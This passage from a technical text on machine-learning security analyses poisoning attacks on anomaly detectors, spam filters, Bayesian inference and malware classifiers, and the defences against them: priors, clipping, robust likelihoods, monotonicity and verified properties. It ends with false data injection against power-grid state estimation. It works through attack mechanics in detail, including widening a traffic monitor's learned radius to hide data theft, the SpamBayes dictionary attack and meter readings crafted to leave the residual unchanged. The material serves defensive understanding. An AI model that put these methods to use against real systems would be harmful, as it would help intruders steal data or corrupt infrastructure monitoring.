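The formula treats ε as a probability that applies to each arriving point separately, but an attacker can send his points together. With a window of 1,000 points, 180 poison requests in a row move the centre by 0.18 radii before any honest request can pull it back. If the server receives 100,000 requests in the month, those 180 make up less than 0.2% of them, far below the critical 15.3%. To rely on the ceiling, a defender needs a limit on the attacker's share that holds over every stretch of traffic about as long as the window, including quiet hours at night. A longer window helps because the attacker has to sustain his share for longer.

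The detector does not enforce a limit on the attacker's share of traffic. Kloft and Laskov call such a limit insufficient on its own because it is passive. The defender could restrict how much each sender contributes to training, but this works only if one attacker cannot pose as many senders.

The ceiling also holds only if the honest mean stays fixed, but detectors update themselves because that mean moves. If it drifts 0.1 radii towards a fixed target, the ceiling measured from the original centre rises by 0.1 radii. For the WebDAV exploit, the attacker would then need to move the centre only the remaining 0.079 radii, and his critical share would fall from 15.2% to 7.3%. If legitimate traffic grows quickly, the false alarm rate also exceeds its cap, and the detector returns to its old centre when it needs a new one. An administrator then has to confirm that the change is legitimate and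 choose a new starting point.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the initial training data contains no poison. If only the centre were wrong at the start, the error would fade as honest points arrived, provided that the detector still accepted them, but the detector might accept the attacker's target in the meantime. The reset makes initial poisoning more serious because every reset would restore the poisoned centre.

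Finally, the radius has to stay fixed. Kloft and Laskov defend this as normal practice, since operators usually set it by hand after looking at alarms. They note that if the detector learned its radius, an attacker could poison that too.

The monitor example shows how serious this second route can be. Suppose the honest minutes have a standard deviation of 10 megabytes, and each week the monitor sets the radius to four standard deviations of the accepted data. The radius starts at 40, as before, and the attacker again raises one minute in ten to the top of the range. The first week's poison moves the centre only to 104, but it raises the standard deviation to 15.3 and so the radius to 61. The top of the range is now 165, instead of the 144 it would be with a fixed radius. After a second week of poison at the new limit, the centre is at 106.5, the radius is 87 and the top of the range is 193.

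The attacker can now send 180 megabytes in a minute without an alarm, although he controls only 10% of the minutes. With a fixed radius, he would have needed to control 50% of them. The centre has moved by only 0.16 of the original radius, so a defender who watched the centre would see little wrong. The cap on false alarms would not help either, because the bottom of the range has fallen from 60 to about 20 and the monitor now rejects fewer honest minutes. Each further week of poison would widen the range again, and this rule sets no limit on its width.

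## Expert priors as extra observations

An expert's belief about normal traffic pulls on the centre along with honest data. The belief's effect depends on how much weight the defender gives it and on whether the defender keeps using it once data arrives.

### Averaging a belief with data

Suppose an expert puts the centre at μ₀ and the detector then records n values xᵢ. As before, training minimises a penalised sum over the centre c:

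Σ (xᵢ − c)² + κ(c − μ₀)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

c = (κμ₀ + Σ xᵢ) / (κ + n)

This is the ordinary mean of n + κ numbers, of which n are real and κ are copies of the expert's guess.

Bayes' theorem leads to the same formula. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the data for each possible centre, to give the posterior, an updated belief about the centre. If honest values are normally distributed around the centre with standard deviation σ, and the expert's prior for the centre is normal with standard deviation τ, the posterior mean is the c above with κ = σ²/τ². The simplest penalty that Barreno and colleagues mention, the sum of the squared parameters, corresponds to a prior centred on zero.

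An expert's sincere belief may also carry little weight, as measured by κ = σ²/τ². Suppose the server's administrator is 95% sure that average traffic lies between 95 and 105 megabytes a minute, so τ is about 2.5. With σ = 10, κ is 16, so his belief is worth the same as 16 minutes of data, and the monitor collects 10,080 minutes a week. To match a full week, he would have to be 95% sure of the average to within 0.2 megabytes a minute. (Neighbouring minutes resemble each other, so a week holds fewer than 10,080 independent observations, but the gap remains large.) No expert knows the average that precisely, so a defender who sets κ as high as a week's data is imposing a policy rather than expressing a belief.

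### Fading priors and extreme values

A prior that is applied only once counts for less as new data arrive, so a patient attacker can wait until it has little effect. If the detector keeps all its data, a prior worth 1,000 minutes makes up 9% of the monitor's estimate after one week and 0.2% after a year. If the detector uses the average-out rule and the prior only sets the starting centre, the prior's weight falls to 37% after one window of new points and to 5% after three.

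A prior also doesn't limit how far a single extreme value can move the estimate. With κ = 20, μ₀ = 0, 80 honest points at 0 and 5 attack points at 1,000, the estimate is 5,000/105, or 47.6. Without the prior it would be 58.8, so the prior removes less than a fifth of the error, and the attacker can undo that reduction by sending 1,240 instead of 1,000. If the detector first clips every value above 3 to 3, the estimate falls to 15/105, or 0.14, so clipping accounts for nearly all of the reduction in this example.

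### Likelihoods that discount outliers

The mean gives extreme values so much influence because it follows from a normal likelihood. Under a normal distribution, a value 1,000 standard deviations from the centre is practically impossible, so the estimate shifts a long way to make it less improbable. A heavy-tailed likelihood allows for occasional distant values, so the estimate shifts less.

The usual choice is Student's t distribution. With three degrees of freedom, a point at distance r from the centre, measured in units of the honest spread, gets a weight proportional to

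4 / (3 + r²)

Its pull on the centre is this weight times r, which rises to a maximum of 1.15 at r = 1.7 and then falls towards zero. The following table applies this likelihood to the same example, with the same normal prior of strength 20 and an assumed honest spread of 1. In the last column, the attack is replaced by an honest change that moves all 85 points to 1,000.

| Method | 5 attack points at 1,000 | 5 attack points at 3 | All 85 points honestly at 1,000 |
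|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no prior | 58.8 | 0.18 | 1,000 |
| Mean with prior | 47.6 | 0.14 | 810 |
| Prior and clipping at 3 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| Prior and Student's t | under 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The t likelihood almost eliminates the effect of the distant attack, but it does the same to the honest change because it treats all 85 points as outliers relative to the prior. A defender who combines a firm prior with a heavy-tailed likelihood therefore needs a person to notice when the prior is out of date. Giving the prior heavy tails as well would help, since enough data could then outweigh it, but an attacker could also supply that much data.

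Generalized Bayesian updating reaches a similar result without changing the model of honest data. It replaces the logarithm of the likelihood with another loss ℓ:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ))

where θ stands for the model's parameters. One choice of ℓ comes from the β-divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

ℓ(θ, x) = −f(x|θ)^β / β + (1/(1 + β)) ∫ f(y|θ)^(1+β) dy

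Here f is the model's probability density. As β approaches zero, the formula becomes ordinary Bayesian updating. If the model is a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown centre, the integral is constant, and each point's weight is proportional to exp(−βr²/2), where r is its distance from the centre in standard deviations. At β = 0.5, a point one standard deviation out keeps 78% of its full weight, one at three keeps 11%, and one at five keeps 0.2%. On clean normal data, the estimate then needs about 19% more observations to be as precise as the mean.

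Both methods still let an attacker place poisoned points where honest points are common. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, built attacks that trade damage against the risk of detection. The Huber loss, which corresponds to a likelihood with a normal middle and heavier, exponential tails, performed poorly as a defence on three of their four data sets. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences tested produced larger prediction errors than training with no defence.

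### A prior that never expires

A defender can stop a prior from fading by adding it again at every update. Suppose the detector keeps a window of w recent points plus κ permanent prior points at the original centre c₀. The calculation below extends the running-average model to this case and is not taken from a published study. It is idealised in assuming that the attacker's share ε is the same in every window, the honest mean and the radius stay fixed, and the detector accepts every honest point.

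Measure distances from c₀ in radii. Once the centre has settled at D, the window holds εw attack points at the edge, each at distance D + 1. The honest points average zero, and so do the prior points. The centre is the mean of them all:

D = εw(D + 1) / (κ + w)

Solving for D gives

D = ε / (1 − ε + κ/w)

With κ = 0 this is the earlier ceiling, ε/(1 − ε). To reach a target at a given D, the attacker now needs a share of

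ε = D(1 + κ/w) / (1 + D)

For the WebDAV exploit at D = 0.179, a prior as strong as the window (κ = w) doubles the critical share from 15.2% to 30.4%. The formula also covers an attacker who supplies all the new data, as in the frog-boiling attack. A prior prevents this attacker from moving the centre beyond D = w/κ, whereas there is no limit without one.

If the honest mean changes, the centre moves by only w/(κ + w) of that change, which is half when κ = w. The prior multiplies the critical share by 1 + κ/w and divides the centre's response to honest change by the same factor. To stop any attacker from getting the WebDAV exploit past the detector, the defender would need κ to be about 5.6 times w, and the centre would then follow only 15% of an honest change.

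On the outbound traffic monitor, the expert prior causes false alarms when honest traffic grows. Suppose honest traffic rises from 100 to 130 megabytes a minute, with a standard deviation of 10 and κ = w. Even if the administrator admits all the new traffic to the training data, the centre settles at 115 and the top of the range at 155. About 0.6% of honest minutes exceed this, so the monitor raises about nine false alarms a day, up from fewer than one. If traffic rises to 150 instead, the top of the range is 165 and the monitor raises about 96 false alarms a day.

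The prior mean has to stay fixed. Bayesian analysts often use last week's posterior as this week's prior, but the prior then includes the attacker's earlier gains. If the prior mean is the previous centre, the balance becomes D(κ + w) = κD + εw(D + 1), and κ cancels. The ceiling returns to ε/(1 − ε), and the prior only slows the attacker's approach to it.

A permanent prior can also limit a learned radius, which an attacker with 10% of the minutes could otherwise widen indefinitely. Suppose the monitor averages an expected variance of 10² with the variance of each week's data, again using κ = w, and sets the radius to four standard deviations. Under the same weekly attack, the top of the range settles at about 191 megabytes, so the 180-megabyte theft still goes undetected. With κ = 3w, it settles at about 151 megabytes, and the theft raises an alarm.

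### SpamBayes and the dictionary attack

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, applies a prior of this kind to every word. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, analysed it and measured how well it withstood poisoning. The filter splits a message into tokens, such as words and parts of web addresses. It works out what fraction of spam and what fraction of legitimate mail contains each token, and P is the spam fraction divided by the sum of the two. The token's score is then

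(s·x + N·P) / (s + N)

where N is the number of training messages that contain the token. The prior has mean x and strength s, with defaults of x = 0.5 and s = 1. A new token that has appeared only in spam scores 0.75 after one message and 0.95 after ten.

SpamBayes labels a message spam, legitimate or "unsure" by combining at most 150 token scores. It chooses the scores farthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. The prior keeps a rare word from dominating the result after a single appearance. Nelson points out that without the prior, a spammer could get a message through by including one word seen only in legitimate mail, because that word would score zero and the filter multiplies scores.

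It does not block the dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends messages that contain a whole dictionary. The user correctly marks them as spam, and the retrained filter associates ordinary words with spam. Legitimate mail then goes to the spam folder until the user gives up on the filter. The attacker needs neither access to the user's computer nor false labels.

Nelson tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 messages built around the e-mail archive of the energy company Enron. He trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, 1% of the enlarged training set. When these contained the 98,568 words of a spelling dictionary, the filter misclassified 18% of legitimate mail. It misclassified 19% with the 25,000 most frequent tokens from Usenet, a system of online discussion groups, and 37% with the top 90,000. Usenet lists work better because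 they include slang and common misspellings. In a simulated attack with every possible token, which no real message could hold, the filter misclassified 96% of legitimate mail.

The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the training data. In the spelling-dictionary attack, 204 messages added seven times as many tokens to the training set as all the original mail contained. The share also varies from word to word. A word that has occurred in 20 legitimate messages and no spam scores 0.02. After 101 attack messages, the attacker has supplied 83% of its appearances, and its score is 0.83. A word that has occurred in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages moves only from 0.20 to 0.23 under the same attack.

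A prior strong enough to stop this attack would badly weaken the filter. To keep the rarer word's score under 0.6, where SpamBayes ignores it, the defender would need s = 281. A genuine spam word would then have to appear in 71 spam messages, and in no legitimate ones, before the filter used it, compared with one spam message at the default s.

Refusing to train on messages of more than 5,000 tokens helps somewhat, and would exclude fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the collection. But the attacker can split his dictionary into pieces of 5,000 words. Sending all 25,000 words 101 times then takes 505 messages, or 4.8% of the training set. Nelson's own remedy was to reject harmful messages before training.

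An attacker can suppress one particular message with much shorter e-mails. In Nelson's example, a company wants a competitor's bid to go unread, so it sends spam that names the competitor, its products and its staff. When the attacker knew half of the target message's tokens and sent 101 e-mails, the filter labelled the target spam or unsure more than 90% of the time. A limit on length would not stop these e-mails, since they are about as long as ordinary mail.

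### Wrong and contaminated priors

The neutral prior of 0.5 in SpamBayes reflects no expert knowledge. More informative priors can come from an administrator's estimate, from another server with similar traffic, or from records that predate the attacker's access. If such a prior is wrong, keeping it permanently at strength κ keeps the centre shifted by κ/(κ + w) times the prior's error.

This shift may benefit the attacker if the prior errs toward the attacker's target. If the administrator believes that normal traffic is 120 megabytes when it is really 100, and κ = w, the centre settles at 110 without any poisoning. It has then moved 0.25 radii, more than the 0.179 needed for the hardest web exploit. If the administrator guesses 80 instead, the centre settles at 90 and the attacker has to move it farther, but legitimate traffic in busy minutes raises more false alarms.

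Some methods avoid the expert and estimate the prior from the training data itself, which lets poison into the prior as well. BayesClean, a defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues proposed in their 2026 paper, works this way. It fits a straight-line model to the data, learning both the strength of the prior on the model's parameters and the amount of noise in the data. It then rejects every point that lies too far from the prediction, measured in predicted standard deviations, and retrains on the rest. The predicted variance for an input x is

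σ²(x) = noise variance + xᵀΣx

where Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the parameters. With a fixed noise variance, σ²(x) would shrink as data accumulated. Because BayesClean learns the noise from the data, poison that fits the line badly can increase σ²(x) and widen the band of accepted points.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a wider band keeps more of the honest points when the poison has already tilted the line. In their experiments, BayesClean did better than most other defences once poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data. But the attacker in these tests designed his points against an undefended model. An attacker who knew about BayesClean could deliberately enlarge the noise estimate, much as he could widen the traffic monitor's learned radius.

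### Choosing the strength under attack

Designers normally choose a penalty by cross-validation, which means they train on part of the data with several penalties and keep the one that best predicts the held-out part. Under attack, the held-out part contains poison too. Suppose the prior mean is 100 and poison has raised the week's average to 110. The held-out minutes also average 110, so cross-validation favours a κ close to zero, which leaves the prior with little influence during an attack, when the defender needs it.

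A small set of trusted data changes the result. If trusted minutes average 102, the best centre is 102, and the κ that produces it satisfies

(100κ + 110 × 10,080) / (κ + 10,080) = 102

which gives κ = 40,320. If the week had contained no poison and had also averaged 102, the best κ would have been zero. The chosen strength therefore rises with the amount of poison.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, found this behaviour in image classifiers based on logistic regression and neural networks. They describe the defender's choice of λ as two nested problems. The inner problem fits the model's parameters to the poisoned training set for a given λ, and the outer problem picks the λ whose fitted model makes the smallest error on the trusted set. Their attacker knows the trusted set but cannot alter it, and chooses poison that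 makes this smallest error as large as possible.

A fixed λ reduced the classifiers' accuracy on clean data when it was too high and let the poison do more damage when it was too low. A λ learned on trusted data increased with the number of poison points and kept the classifiers both accurate and robust. For neural networks, separate penalties for different layers helped further, because the attack could affect the later layers more. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that earlier attack studies made learning algorithms look weaker than they are by holding λ constant while the amount of poison grew.

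For the traffic monitor, a defender with enough trusted minutes could average them and ignore the rest of the data. The method is more useful for a model with thousands of parameters, where a small trusted set is enough to choose one penalty but not to fit the whole model. The trusted set has to be recent. If honest traffic has risen to 110 and the trusted minutes date from last year, the procedure treats the growth as poison and strengthens the prior to counter it.

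### Beliefs about the attacker

A defender may also have beliefs about what the attacker wants, what he can send and how likely he is to try. David Rios Insua, Roi Naveiro and other decision analysts have developed adversarial risk analysis, which expresses such beliefs as probability distributions over the attacker's goals, resources and knowledge. Classical game theory, by contrast, usually assumes that each side knows the other's goals. The defender draws many possible attackers from these distributions and works out each one's best action, which gives him a forecast of attacks. He then chooses the defence with the best expected result against that forecast.

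For poisoning, the forecast can set the weight of each training point. Let h(x) be the density of honest values, a(x) the forecast density of attack values and π the prior probability that a given minute is poisoned. By Bayes' theorem,

P(attack | x) = π·a(x) / (π·a(x) + (1 − π)·h(x))

Suppose the administrator expects an attacker to stay just inside the monitor's threshold, anywhere from 130 to 140 megabytes, and sets π at 1%. A minute at 140 is then an attack with probability 0.987, so the monitor gives it 1.3% of the usual weight in the mean. An attacker who raises one minute in ten to 140 moves the centre by less than 0.1 megabytes instead of 4. Honest data can lose weight too, and a busy honest minute at 130 keeps only about 30% of its weight.

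An attacker can defeat this by behaving differently from the forecast. If he raises one minute in ten to 125, where a(x) is zero, the monitor counts every poisoned minute in full and the centre moves by 2.5 megabytes. A wider forecast would discount those minutes, but it would also discount more honest traffic. Much of the research on this approach concerns evasion, where the defender has to anticipate a change to one incoming message rather than a whole campaign, as he does with poisoning.

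### Attacks on Bayesian inference itself

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, studied an attacker who deletes or duplicates genuine observations and never has to invent one. If he keeps aᵢ copies of observation i, the posterior becomes

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × Π f(xᵢ|θ)^aᵢ

The attacker controls the exponents but cannot change the prior. In this first version, he had to specify the complete posterior he wanted to produce.

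*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker specifies only the quantity he wants to change, such as the posterior mean of one parameter θ. A small increase in aᵢ, the weight on observation xᵢ, changes that mean at a rate equal to the posterior covariance between θ and log f(xᵢ|θ). The attacker can estimate this rate from posterior samples. He then deletes the observations that keep the mean from moving in the direction he wants, and recalculates the rates as the posterior changes. For the centre of a normal model, the rate is (xᵢ − c)/(κ + n), where c is the posterior mean, n is the number of observations and κ is the number of observations the prior is worth. A stronger prior therefore reduces the effect of deleting an observation, just as it reduces the effect of inserting one.

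In one experiment, a regulator used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse to assess whether frequently flooded land contains more zinc. On the full data, the estimated effect of frequent flooding was 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. After the attacker deleted 20 samples (13%), the estimate was 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. The attacker deleted less extreme samples as well as the obvious extremes. In another experiment, on radon levels in 919 homes, deleting a handful of observations reversed a decision.

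The soil experiment tests only a very weak prior. The regulator's prior for the flooding effect had a standard deviation of 10, while the data alone determined the effect to within about 0.12. By the ratio of the variances, the prior counted for roughly a fortieth of one soil sample. A stronger prior with the same centre would not have helped, because it was centred on zero, the value the attacker wanted. Statisticians often centre a prior on "no effect" as a cautious default.

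The intruder at the server cannot delete records, but he can get quiet, legitimate minutes excluded from training by deliberately pushing them above the threshold, because the monitor leaves out every minute that raised an alarm. Removing the quietest tenth this way would raise the centre by about 2 megabytes but would trigger a thousand alarms a week. Deletion is a greater danger where an insider or a compromised collector can discard data silently.

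Naveiro and colleagues also aimed the attack at the model's uncertainty. In a simulated regression, they increased the posterior variance of one parameter more than tenfold while its mean stayed close to the original value. Against a detector that learns its radius, this would work like the widening attack on the traffic monitor. Naveiro and colleagues note that a defender can use the same calculation as an audit, looking for small sets of observations whose removal would reverse a decision and checking those records by hand.

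## Expert rules that restrict what the model can learn

Enough contradictory data will override a prior, but it cannot override a constraint, because training can only choose among models that satisfy the constraint. The fixed output range of the neural networks at the water treatment plant was one such constraint.

For the monitor of outbound traffic, the simplest constraint is a ceiling. Suppose the administrator knows that the server has no legitimate reason to send more than 150 megabytes a minute, and sets the monitor to raise an alarm above 150 whatever range it has learned. Even an attacker who supplies all the training data, or who widens a learned radius, can add only 50 megabytes a minute to the usual 100 without raising an alarm. Copying the database takes eight hours instead of five. The ceiling does not stop a slower theft, and it goes out of date as the business grows. About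 33 honest minutes a day exceed the ceiling if honest traffic rises to an average of 130 megabytes a minute with a standard deviation of 10, and half of all honest minutes exceed it if the average rises to 150.

### Monotone classifiers

Malware detectors and many spam filters learn from labelled examples and combine thousands of features into a suspicion score, so an expert cannot set a ceiling for each one. He may still know in which direction a feature should count. A score f is monotone if

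xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

In other words, raising a feature never lowers the score.

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of a program's features and flags any program that scores at least 4. Changing the computer's startup settings counts 3, using a packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) counts 2, and importing a common printing library counts −2. Malware with the first two features scores 5. If the attacker also imports the printing library, even without using it, the score falls to 3 and the malware passes. This trick fails if training allows no negative weights. Microsoft explains that the attacker then has to remove malicious features, which may stop the malware from working.

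Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured how much this rule reduces detection. They first examined which features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. An attacker can easily make a program import an extra library, but removing one that the program uses is harder. An attacker can also strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but cannot easily obtain one, so the signature feature has the value 1 when the signature is missing. They dropped features that an attacker could change in both directions, such as the internet addresses the program contacts, and kept 8 of 13 categories in whole or in part.

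Both classifiers were trained on scans of Windows programs made before each of five dates and tested on the 40,000 scans that followed. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.9%. The monotone classifier detected 61.9% at 1.0%. It also used fewer features, so the loss of about 13 percentage points reflects both the constraint and the missing features.

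Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either classifier flagged it. With both set to raise fewer false alarms, the pair detected 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone classifier caught 56% of malware, and the attacker could not hide those programs with any of the easy changes. The attacker could still hide the 17% that only the other classifier caught.

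### Poisoning a monotone classifier

Monotonicity limits poisoning much less than it limits evasion. A traffic monitor that reacts only to high values is already monotone, since more traffic never looks less suspicious. But its threshold still depends on the data, so an attacker who moves the monitor's centre from 100 to 140 megabytes can send 180 megabytes without raising an alarm.

In a classifier, the rule does stop poison from turning a suspicious feature into evidence of innocence. As an invented example, let each feature have the weight

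w = max(0, ln(m/b))

where m and b are the shares of malicious and harmless training programs that contain it. A feature found in 30% of malware and 3% of harmless programs has a weight of 2.3. If the training set holds 1,000 harmless programs, an attacker who adds 386 more, all harmless and all with this feature, raises b to 30% and the weight falls to zero. If he adds 1,000, an unconstrained weight would fall to −0.54 and the feature would help his malware pass. The constraint keeps it at zero, but by then the detector already ignores the feature.

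The rule also does not prevent poisoning that causes false alarms. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes makes the filter treat ordinary words as more suspicious, and a monotone filter can learn to do the same.

Incer and colleagues assumed that the attacker had not influenced the training data. This is hard to guarantee, because their results show that the classifier needed regular retraining. A monotone model trained on data up to March 2013 detected 57% of the malware that came next but only 44% of the malware from June 2014, and its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%.

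### Features that an attacker can only raise

A monotone classifier protects only against changes that raise its features, and adding content to a file can lower some of them. Suppose 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a suspicious value, so the feature "share of suspicious bytes" is 10%. If the attacker appends 1,000 bytes without that value, the share falls to 5% and the classifier's score can fall too.

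Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, tested how much this matters. They compared EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features that includes shares of this kind, with 40 features they chose because an attacker without the source code would find them hard to lower. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 Windows malware samples that each detector had recognised. AUC in the table is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious program above a random harmless one.

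| Detector | AUC, EMBER | Samples that resisted, EMBER | AUC, expert features | Samples that resisted, expert features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |

On EMBER, the constraint reduced accuracy and gave no protection. On the expert features, it raised resistance by only one point and lowered AUC by 16. The choice of features therefore provided most of the protection against these attacks. However, the attacks were automated and limited to 60 seconds each, so a more patient attacker might do better against the ordinary trees. The monotone detector has a proof that covers any sequence of the changes its designers considered.

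Gimenez and colleagues also proved a converse, that any detector that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on transformed features. For instance, an attacker may replace one Windows function for opening files with an equivalent one, which lowers the count of the first. The sum of the two counts stays the same, so a monotone classifier can safely use it. The proof builds the new features from the robust detector's scores, so it does not give designers a way to find them.

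### A test on Android malware

The most extensive recent comparison is by Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*. They used 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, trained detectors on those from 2021, and updated each detector monthly with labels for the 400 apps it was least certain about. The attacker knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app, each time choosing the piece that lowered the model's score most. In the test under attack, all malware from January 2022 onwards was altered this way, and the altered apps could enter retraining with correct labels.

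The table gives F1 scores in percent for July 2022 to December 2024.

| Model | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, under attack | Monotone, with or without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 17.4 | 13.1 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 |

The attacker never evaded a monotone detector. But the ordinary neural network scored higher than the monotone one, even under attack.

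MalSets, proposed by Herzog and colleagues, loses less because it constrains only its last step. A flexible network first turns each feature of an app into a list of numbers. The detector then keeps the largest value at each position across all the lists and combines these maxima with non-negative weights. If one feature gives (5, 0) and another gives (1, 2), the maxima are (5, 2), and adding more features cannot reduce them. MalSets also converts each feature's name with a general text encoder, so it can use features that first appear after training.

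Monotonicity limits detection more when the detector uses fewer features. With the 10,000 features that most of the detectors used, 32% of the malware samples had a harmless counterpart, an app with all the same features and possibly more. With every feature available, only 3% did. A monotone detector has to score the harmless app at least as high as the malware, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the app.

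The monotonicity constraint lowered the MalSets design's score by 9.7 points when nobody attacked. Under attack, the constrained version scored only 1.7 points higher than the ordinary version, which had learned from the altered apps. The difference was 8.1 points when the attacker also made the apps look harmless enough to avoid selection for labelling. A defender who can label evasive malware quickly therefore has less reason to use the constraint.

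These tests concern added features. Herzog and colleagues left removing features out of scope, and they state that monotonicity does not prevent poisoning. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) covers both insertions and deletions, because its training method assumes that an attacker can often delete content easily. Gimenez and colleagues left network packets to future work, so the main evidence still comes from malware files.

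### Rules verified for every possible input

Monotonicity is one of several properties that an expert can demand. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, trained classifiers to satisfy up to five at once. Their classifier computes a score F(x) and flags x if the score is at least zero. One property, stability, limits the influence of a feature that an attacker can change freely:

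|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c

for all x and x′ that differ only in that feature. Another requires that changing cheap features cannot clear an input that the classifier considers malicious with at least 98% confidence. A third, redundancy, makes the attacker change features from several groups before he can clear such an input. The last limits how much the score can change when every feature changes slightly.

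Many earlier methods tested robustness only around particular examples, so robustness could fail on new data. Chen and colleagues used a solver that searches all possible inputs for a pair that breaks the rule. Their example classifier detects web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency. Such pages often run many background tasks, so more tasks should never lower the score. The solver found that a page with three tasks scored lower than an otherwise identical page with one. The training procedure added a constraint to rule out this result, retrained the model and ran the solver again, repeating these steps until no pair broke the rule. Training fails if the constraints contradict one another.

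The team studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum to decide which features were cheap to change. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those with longer names. Accounts with more followers also cost more. The classifier could treat a large following as evidence of innocence because an attacker would have to pay for it.

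With all five properties, the Twitter spam detector found 81.6% of spam accounts, down from 87.0%, and its false positive rate rose from 2.3% to 2.4%. The mining detector still caught every malicious page, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. Training a spam detector with verified properties took about 29 hours, compared with a minute for an ordinary one.

Chen and colleagues designed these rules against evasion, but the stability rule also limits some poisoning. Whatever the training data contains, the model cannot learn to let one cheap feature change the score by more than c. The protection depends on c, which they set to 8 for Twitter accounts. That is a loose limit, because on the usual logistic scale a drop of 8 can take an account from 98% suspicion to 2%. The high-confidence rule is stricter for these accounts, but poison can still lower the model's confidence, and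 the rule does not cover an account that the model rates at 90%.

### Penalties that match the attacker's changes

A regularizer can also express what an expert knows about evasion. In a linear classifier with weights w, changing the features by δ changes the score by Σ wⱼδⱼ. The largest possible drop depends on how the attacker can spread his changes:

| Limit on the attacker | Largest drop in the score |
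|---|---|
| Changes add up to at most k | k × the largest \|wⱼ\| |
| No single change exceeds k | k × the sum of all \|wⱼ\| |

Where changing each feature takes effort, as in spam or malware, the first limit fits better. The defender should then penalise the largest weight, which spreads the weights evenly. Suppose two detectors use the same four features and flag anything that scores at least 4, and a malicious message has all four features. With weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the message scores 8, and removing the first feature brings it down to 3. With four weights of 2, it also scores 8, but the attacker has to remove three features to get below 4.

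*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) applies this penalty to Android malware. In experiments reported in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), detection fell most gradually under this penalty when attackers changed few features. On images of handwritten digits, a standard penalty on the squared weights did better against attackers who changed many pixels slightly. Russu, Demontis and colleagues likewise recommend choosing the penalty to suit the expected kind of evasion in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (2016).

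Even weights make evasion harder but not impossible. Herzog and colleagues included the Android detector with even weights in their comparison, and the attacker who knew the model evaded it every time. He could add 100 pieces of code, each of which might bring several features. Against poisoning, a penalty has the same weakness as a prior, because enough data can outweigh it. A fixed upper limit on each weight would hold regardless of the data, but an attacker could still shift many weights at once, as the dictionary attack does.

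Russu and colleagues extended the approach to kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. A suitable similarity function and unequal penalties for the two kinds of error made the classifier enclose the legitimate data more tightly. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) explains that the attacker then has to imitate legitimate data more closely, which may be impossible if his file must contain a working exploit. But the boundary still follows the training data, so an attacker who can add examples that the learner accepts as legitimate can extend it towards his target.

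### Physical laws and false meter readings

The operators of a power grid can check meter readings against physics. They use the model

z = Hx + e

where z holds the readings, x the unknown state of the grid and e the measurement errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. In the common linear approximation, the state consists of voltage phase angles, whose differences determine how much power flows along each line. The operator estimates the state by least squares,

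x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

and calculates the residual r = z − Hx̂. A large residual means that the readings contradict one another, so the operator raises an alarm if the sum of its squares exceeds a threshold.

Suppose two identical lines connect two substations. The unknown x is the difference in phase angle, in units such that each line carries x megawatts. Two meters measure the flow on each line and a third measures the total, so H = (1, 1, 2)ᵀ. The readings are 10.2, 9.6 and 20.1, which give

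x̂ = (10.2 + 9.6 + 2 × 20.1) / 6 = 10

The residual is (0.2, −0.4, 0.1), and the squares of its entries add up to 0.21, which is below the alarm threshold of 1. If the first meter develops a fault and reads 6 megawatts too high, the estimate rises to 11 and the squares add up to 32.6, so the operator notices.

Engineers had developed such tests for faulty meters, including several faults that interact. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, described attacks that pass them. The attacker picks any error c that he wants in the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

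z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old one. In the example, an attacker who wants the estimate to be 3 megawatts too high adds 3, 3 and 6 to the readings. They become 13.2, 12.6 and 26.1, the estimate is 13, and the squares still add up to 0.21.

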